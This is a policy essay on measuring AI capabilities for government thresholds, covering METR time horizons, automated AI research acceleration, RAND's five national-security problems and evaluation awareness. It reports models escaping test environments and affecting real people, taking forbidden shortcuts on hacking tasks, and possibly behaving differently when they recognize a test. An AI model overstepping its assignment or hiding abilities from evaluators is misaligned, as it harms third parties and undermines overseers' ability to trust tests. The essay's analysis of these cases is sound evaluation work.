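The testing group METR expresses an AI system's autonomy as a length of time, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers estimate how long a human expert takes to do each task in a large set, most of which are software tasks. They then have an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and they fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

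A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that an AI can run unattended for 12 hours, and it may finish the task much sooner. It means that the AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert 12 hours. If *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how steeply performance falls, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The figures that Huxiu gave for GPT-6, which were 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent, make *b* about 0.59. The rest of the curve follows:

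| Time an expert needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 99 percent |
| 70 minutes | 80 percent |
| 4 hours | 66 percent |
| 12 hours | 50 percent |
| 40 hours | 33 percent |

The top row extrapolates the curve far beyond the range where anyone can measure it well, and real performance on very short tasks is probably better than it shows. The bottom row matters more than it seems, because an attacker who gets three independent attempts at a 40-hour task has about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

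The horizon has grown faster than people expected. METR's early results implied a doubling every seven months, or about a 3.3-fold increase per year. AISI calculates from METR's later data that the length of software tasks models can complete with 80 percent reliability has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is about a 7.2-fold increase per year. That is close to AISI's own estimate for cyber tasks before Mythos Preview. Because the two organizations used different tasks, this agreement makes it less likely that either figure is an accident of the tasks chosen.

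The tests are now running out of difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of six to 98 hours. Huxiu's figure for GPT-6, published in September, falls well inside that interval. If both figures come from the same kind of test, an official could not tell from them whether autonomy had improved between the two dates, although GPT-6 Astra was clearly stronger in other ways. AISI had the same problem in cyber, where Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

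Governments have done little with the measure. The June 2026 order sets a threshold only for cyber abilities. An agency that chose the eight-hour threshold after the 2025 roundtable would also have needed an agreed response, and nobody had proposed one. Possible responses to a longer horizon include checks on unsupervised software, limits on what AI agents may access, and help for programmers who lose their jobs.

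A long horizon also does not indicate whether a system will stay within its instructions. The escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was one of several cases that summer in which companies' models reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that most of the models got in by basic means, so a threshold for advanced hacking ability would not have predicted these cases.

OpenAI has since built a test of whether models try to take forbidden shortcuts when given very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, tried to take them in 56 percent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, although a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The more capable model was safer by this measure, so planners can't judge how well a model will obey restrictions from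 its capability alone. OpenAI designed the test after the July incident, so it could not have served as a warning.

### Would a forecast of AGI have helped?

The thresholds worked best where somebody had written them down and could test them directly:

| Case | Was there a clear threshold? | What happened | Did the warning come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hacking ability | Yes, in writing since 2025 | Safeguards and limited access | Yes, before release |
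| Fable 5 jailbreak | No | Withdrawal of two models | Disputed whether there was a danger |
| AI-assisted attacks on known weaknesses | No | General alerts and faster repairs | About three months ahead |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes, but hard to test | Safeguards as a precaution | Unknown, and the laboratory evidence came late |
| Long autonomous work | A measure, but no threshold | No agreed response | No, for the July incident |

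Officials who knew for certain in March 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2028 would still not have known that attackers could soon build exploits much faster, that novices gained more from AI at a desk than in a laboratory, or that a model would get out of its test environment that summer. All of this would have been equally compatible with AGI arriving in 2035. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Gary Marcus wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the question of whether it is AGI is "a red herring", since AI can do harm without being AGI.

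People who plan around AGI can fairly point to Anthropic's statement that it had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to build exploits, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Someone who expected AI to improve quickly at almost everything would have been less surprised in April than someone who projected AISI's eight-month doubling time forward. That is a good reason to track the general pace of progress alongside each dangerous ability. But that expectation was useful because of the pace it predicted, and METR's and AISI's doubling times gave officials a figure for that pace, which they could check and correct every few months without settling on a date for AGI.

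## What can a list of capabilities miss?

A list of capabilities can only help evaluators catch the abilities on it. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits emerged without specific training, but cyberattacks were already on every major list, so evaluators were testing for them. A new skill in an area nobody was testing could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Abilities from outside the list

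Researchers have usually designed new proteins with specialized models such as RFdiffusion. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can do much of this work using reasoning and ordinary computer code. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and asked it to design small proteins that would bind to them. Specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In the laboratory, 35 of the 322 designs (about 11 percent) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

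RFdiffusion, the specialized model, may still have a higher success rate in laboratory experiments. Its original paper reported a rate of 19 percent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the OpenAI experiment. The comparison is rough because the two models were tested in separate experiments. On MotifBench, a computer-only test of designing proteins around a required structure, 43.7 percent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's. Laboratory tests have not yet confirmed that lead.

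A protein that binds to its target is usually more useful to a drug company than to a terrorist. But GPT-6.2's protein design result matters to planners because it changes which models they need to watch. President Biden's 2023 order set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models, which made sense when specialized models were the likely source of biological design skills. A government that tested only those specialized models for protein design would have missed GPT-6.2's ability.

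But some testers were already looking at general models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's previous model excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. OpenAI gave that model to a limited group of organizations in June, five months before it announced the GPT-6 results.

Officials can reduce this blind spot by giving general models the same tests as specialized ones. If they worry about what a protein-design program can do, they should also run its benchmarks on every leading chatbot. These tests wouldn't reveal abilities that no existing tool has. To find those, a government could give specialists from many fields a few weeks with each new model and ask them what it can do that the last one couldn't. An open-ended search has no pass mark, so it can't trigger a response by itself, but officials can use the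 findings to decide what to add to the list.

### Small gains at every step

Thresholds for separate abilities can also miss the effect of modest improvements in all of them. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and a group without AI has a 50 percent chance of completing each one. AI raises that to 70 percent. The government's plan calls for action only when AI brings the success rate at some step to 80 percent, so nothing happens. But the group has to complete all five steps, and its chance of doing so has risen more than fivefold:

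| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent |
| 63 percent | 10 percent |
| 70 percent | 17 percent |
| 80 percent | 33 percent |

A government that wanted to act when the overall chance reached 10 percent would have to set the threshold for each step at about 63 percent.

The calculation assumes that groups that succeed at one step are no more or less likely than others to succeed at the next. If the same talented people succeeded at every step, the overall chance would rise only from 50 to 70 percent. One difficult step can also hold back the whole project. If AI didn't help with the last step and only one group in 20 could manage it, the overall chance could not exceed 5 percent, however much AI helped with the others.

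The 2025 laboratory trial with novices gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the multiplication. Its pooled estimate of AI's benefit was about 1.4 times, which happens to match the improvement at each step in this example. Yet the people with AI completed the whole core sequence no more often than those without it, though the trial was small.

Evaluators can avoid guessing how the steps combine by testing the whole project. AISI does this for cyberattacks with its ranges, and OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity includes automating an entire operation. This is harder in biology, but Anthropic has tried something similar with its Claude models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Thirteen of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they couldn't have finished within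 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

Saving that much time did not make the plans workable. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. An evaluator who measured only the time saved would have seen a much more worrying result. A test of the whole project still needs a pass mark, however. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's next biology threshold, but complains that outsiders can't tell what score would have crossed it.

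### AI research that speeds up everything else

Some lists, including OpenAI's, cover automated AI research, but the June 2026 executive order covers only cyber abilities. Leaving out automated AI research is riskier than leaving out most other abilities, because faster AI research could make every danger on the list arrive sooner.

AISI's February 2026 estimate implied that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was growing by a factor of about 5.9 a year. If the pace of progress then doubled, the yearly factor would be 5.9 × 5.9, or about 35. An agency that reviewed its thresholds every January might find that one had become useless by summer.

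METR found some evidence of such a speedup at one company, Anthropic, which it studied for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It examined employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

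The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous rate of progress depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

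Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' output. Better models come from larger training runs and better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

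Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, so a two- to threefold improvement requires work to go about four to nine times faster. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that the work would need to go ten times faster today. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, but METR's earlier research found that people are poor at estimating such speedups.

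Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That requires the acceleration to keep compounding, with better AI doing more research and producing still better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson says the key question is whether this loop is strong enough to speed up over time without extra computing power. He thinks METR's findings make such an acceleration moderately more likely, and full automation of AI research clearly closer.

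Karthik Tadepalli gives AI less credit in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He uses a model in which progress in methods depends on labor *L*, whether human or AI, and computing power for experiments *C*:

progress = *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵

If AI doubled effective labor and Anthropic also doubled its computing power for experiments, progress would double, but the extra computing power would account for nearly half of the increase. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. He puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from the computing power used for experiments.

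The disagreement affects what a government should do. If AI's help causes most of the acceleration, officials need to know how companies use their best models internally. If computing power for experiments matters about as much, restricting it would slow progress more, and analysts could look for signs of that computing power abroad.

In either case, agencies should review their thresholds according to the pace of progress rather than at fixed intervals. They could promise a new review whenever the best models have improved by as much as they used to in six months. This only works where evaluators have access to the models, and METR needed Anthropic's cooperation even to produce a heavily redacted report.

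### RAND's five national security problems

In testimony to the Senate in March 2025, Jim Mitre described five problems that AGI could cause and suggested using them to judge the next National Defense Strategy. He drew on a paper he had written with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. The five problems can also serve as a broader test of what a list of capabilities covers.

| Problem | Does a capability list catch it? | What else should officials watch? |
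|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Mostly | The defenses the weapon would have to beat |
| Dangerous weapons in nonexperts' hands | Mostly | The cost of materials and equipment |
| Shifts in the balance of power | Poorly | How quickly each country adopts AI |
| AI systems acting independently | Only in part | How the systems behave |
| Instability between rivals | Hardly at all | What rival governments believe |

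A list handles the first two problems best because each depends on a specific ability. The first is a wonder weapon, and Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws that one surprise cyberattack could leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. Evaluators can measure much of this ability on a cyber range, although the result of a real attack would also depend on how well the enemy protected its networks. The second is the "malicious mentor", an AI that explains to a nonexpert how to develop a dangerous weapon, and uplift studies test for this directly. Mitre noted that knowing how to build a weapon isn't the same as building it, which fits the laboratory results.

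AI can shift power without crossing any threshold of skill. Suppose a country protects its mobile missile launchers by moving and hiding them, and its rival's analysts have time to study only one in 20 satellite photographs. An AI no better than those analysts could still study every photograph. The AI would show only ordinary human skill on tests, but the launchers would be much easier to find. Mitre lists "hiders versus finders" among the military balances AI could upset, along with precision against mass and centralized against decentralized command.

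He also argues that adopting a technology often matters more than inventing it first. Planners should therefore track how many units use AI, what they use it for and how much it speeds up their decisions. A forecast of AGI wouldn't supply these facts either, since two countries could get the same system on the same day and start using it years apart.

The fourth problem concerns AI that acts on the world independently, perhaps against its operators' wishes. A capability test can show whether a model is able to break out of a restricted environment, which is a separate question from whether it will try. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that during a cyber test AISI ran in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access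 on, which was its normal practice at the time, and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

Everyone's list already included hacking, which the exercise was meant to test, but it didn't cover whether the model would keep to its assignment. Planners can add tests of conduct, in which evaluators give a system the means and a reason to exceed its instructions and record what it does. They also need a plan for when such a system escapes control. In a video accompanying his testimony, Mitre urged the government to prepare for contingencies such as loss of control and a Chinese technological surprise.

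Instability depends heavily on what governments fear, so tests of AI systems reveal little about it. Mitre warned that beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and whether the first country to get it would gain an advantage, could become as important as the technology. The Trump administration's talk of winning a race for Super Intelligence might alarm Beijing even if American AI could do nothing new. Diplomats and intelligence analysts would have to find out how Chinese leaders understood the phrase. An exact list of American AI capabilities might help them explain what it meant, but publishing the list could also frighten a rival with weaker AI.

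Mitre's five problems are a reason to use AGI as a prompt for thinking broadly, because a planner who started with hacking and biological weapons might never have asked about the balance of power. But once the problems have been described, each needs its own evidence, and most of that evidence has nothing to do with whether a machine is generally intelligent.

### When a model suspects it is being tested

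A list of capabilities is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and tests can understate what a system can do, often for ordinary reasons. Evaluators may set too small a budget or run the model with poor software, which is why Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter.

A newer worry is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of that research, reports that in nearly every run of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested.

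This doesn't establish that the model hid any ability. A student who realizes that a practice exercise is an exam may work harder, and a model might too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic measures how often its models recognize a test but says little about whether this improves or worsens their behavior, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders don't know which way to adjust the results.

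A negative test result could be much less reassuring if models hide their abilities. In the earlier worked example, a negative result lowered the chance of a dangerous ability from 20 to about 5 percent. If models with the ability hid it in half the cases where the test would otherwise detect it, the test would find 40 percent of them instead of 80. A negative result would then leave a 14 percent chance, which is high enough to justify the extra monitoring in that example.

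Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The limitations it lists for this argument include that hidden capabilities could be stronger than Anthropic believes and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to the July incident, found that Mythos 5 often assumed its real targets were part of a simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies and recommends treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing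 is real.

Evaluators can check how much a model's recognition of a test affects its results by giving it the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once in a setting that closely resembles ordinary use. A large difference would show that they can't rely on the result of the obvious test. Evidence from real use also helps, especially for abilities whose use leaves traces, such as breaking into computer systems. Officials can also leave a safety margin by starting their response at a capability level somewhat below the one they fear.

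### "Agentic AI" is vague too

Replacing "AGI" with a narrower term doesn't guarantee precision. Military and industry writers now often call for "agentic AI", which usually means AI that can plan and carry out several steps with little supervision. *Lost in Definition*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reviews how leading companies use the term.

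The companies disagreed on whether an agent needs a language model, memory, the ability to learn, the ability to plan, some way of perceiving its surroundings, or other systems and people to work with. They agreed only that it needs autonomy, but they meant different things by it. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consulting firm McKinsey appears to count them as rudimentary agents.

Suppose the Army asks for "agentic capabilities" to manage supplies. One company offers a chatbot that drafts a delivery plan for an officer to approve. Another offers a system that sends trucks out without asking anyone. Both satisfy the request, but a mistake by the second could leave a unit without ammunition before an officer noticed. CSIS warns that buyers could get less autonomy than they paid for, or more than they realized. Testers would also struggle, because one standard can't cover everything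 from a short script to a system that makes decisions.

CSIS proposes sorting systems by what they do in an organization. Buyers would specify where a system fits into the work, what it may start without approval, whether it works with people or other AI systems, who is responsible for its actions, and which human routines it disrupts. They would also consider how earlier design choices shape its output. Companies would have to supply a sheet covering these points, and systems with more autonomy would face harder tests.

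With such a sheet, the Army could specify that the supply system may send up to 20 trucks without approval but needs approval to send more, and that the depot commander is responsible in both cases. An inspector could check the records for violations. Rules like these are much clearer than the word "agentic", although CSIS's own distinction between "high-autonomy" and "low-autonomy" systems needs to be spelled out in the same way before anyone can use it to decide which tests apply.

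The proposal also suits a buyer better than a defender, who doesn't know where a hostile system fits into an enemy's organization or what its operators allow it to do. Nobody could apply the 2025 roundtable's threshold of operating autonomously "over long periods" without specifying a length of time and a success rate. Analysts assessing a rival's system would also have to estimate from its effects how long it operates autonomously and how often it succeeds.

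Still, a narrower term is easier to make precise. The Army's supply officers can decide what "agentic" means for their trucks without consulting everyone else who uses the word. An agency could also define AGI for itself, but the number it used to measure AGI would have to represent nearly the whole range of human thought.

### Does AGI come back under another name?

Many of these repairs make a list more general. Officials would search for unexpected abilities, test AI systems on whole projects, follow the overall pace of progress and keep adding entries. A defender of AGI could say that the critics still rely on the concept even though they no longer use the term.

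A threshold for one named ability can depend on a measure of general ability. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, as Cotra describes it, requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the quickest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. To measure progress, METR reported results from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

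That brings back generality but leaves out the human standard. If the pace of progress doubles, an agency can test models twice as often without deciding how close they are to human ability. It also doesn't have to plan around a particular date, and it can return to its old schedule if progress slows again.

A general index shares some of the problems of scores for AGI, because the result depends on which benchmarks it includes. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 spans Anthropic's threshold of two. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, and Mowshowitz objects to the company not applying its threshold for automated research to Mythos 5.2. Tadepalli calculates that AI deserves less than half the credit for the acceleration, which would make the second condition disputable too.

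This dispute resembles the one over whether Astra is AGI, but it should be easier to settle because everyone involved is arguing about the speed of one company's progress and what caused it. Access to the redacted data would narrow the disagreement, whereas more facts about Astra wouldn't settle what AGI means.

Adding entries to a list can bring AGI back in another way. The list might eventually cover most cognitive tasks, and someone could add up the results and call the total general intelligence. Planners don't have to do this, and the total would have the main flaw of the ten-ability score, which is that it doesn't show which defenses to buy.

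A more practical danger of revision is that a company could loosen a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons before its August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

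Anthropic had good reason to revise its policy, so the timing alone isn't evidence of bad faith. In May, METR (2026) had criticized the company's February report for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The July policy includes a threshold for that kind of acceleration. An outside reviewer could still guard against convenient changes by applying both the old and new thresholds for a year and publishing any case in which a model crosses only the old one.
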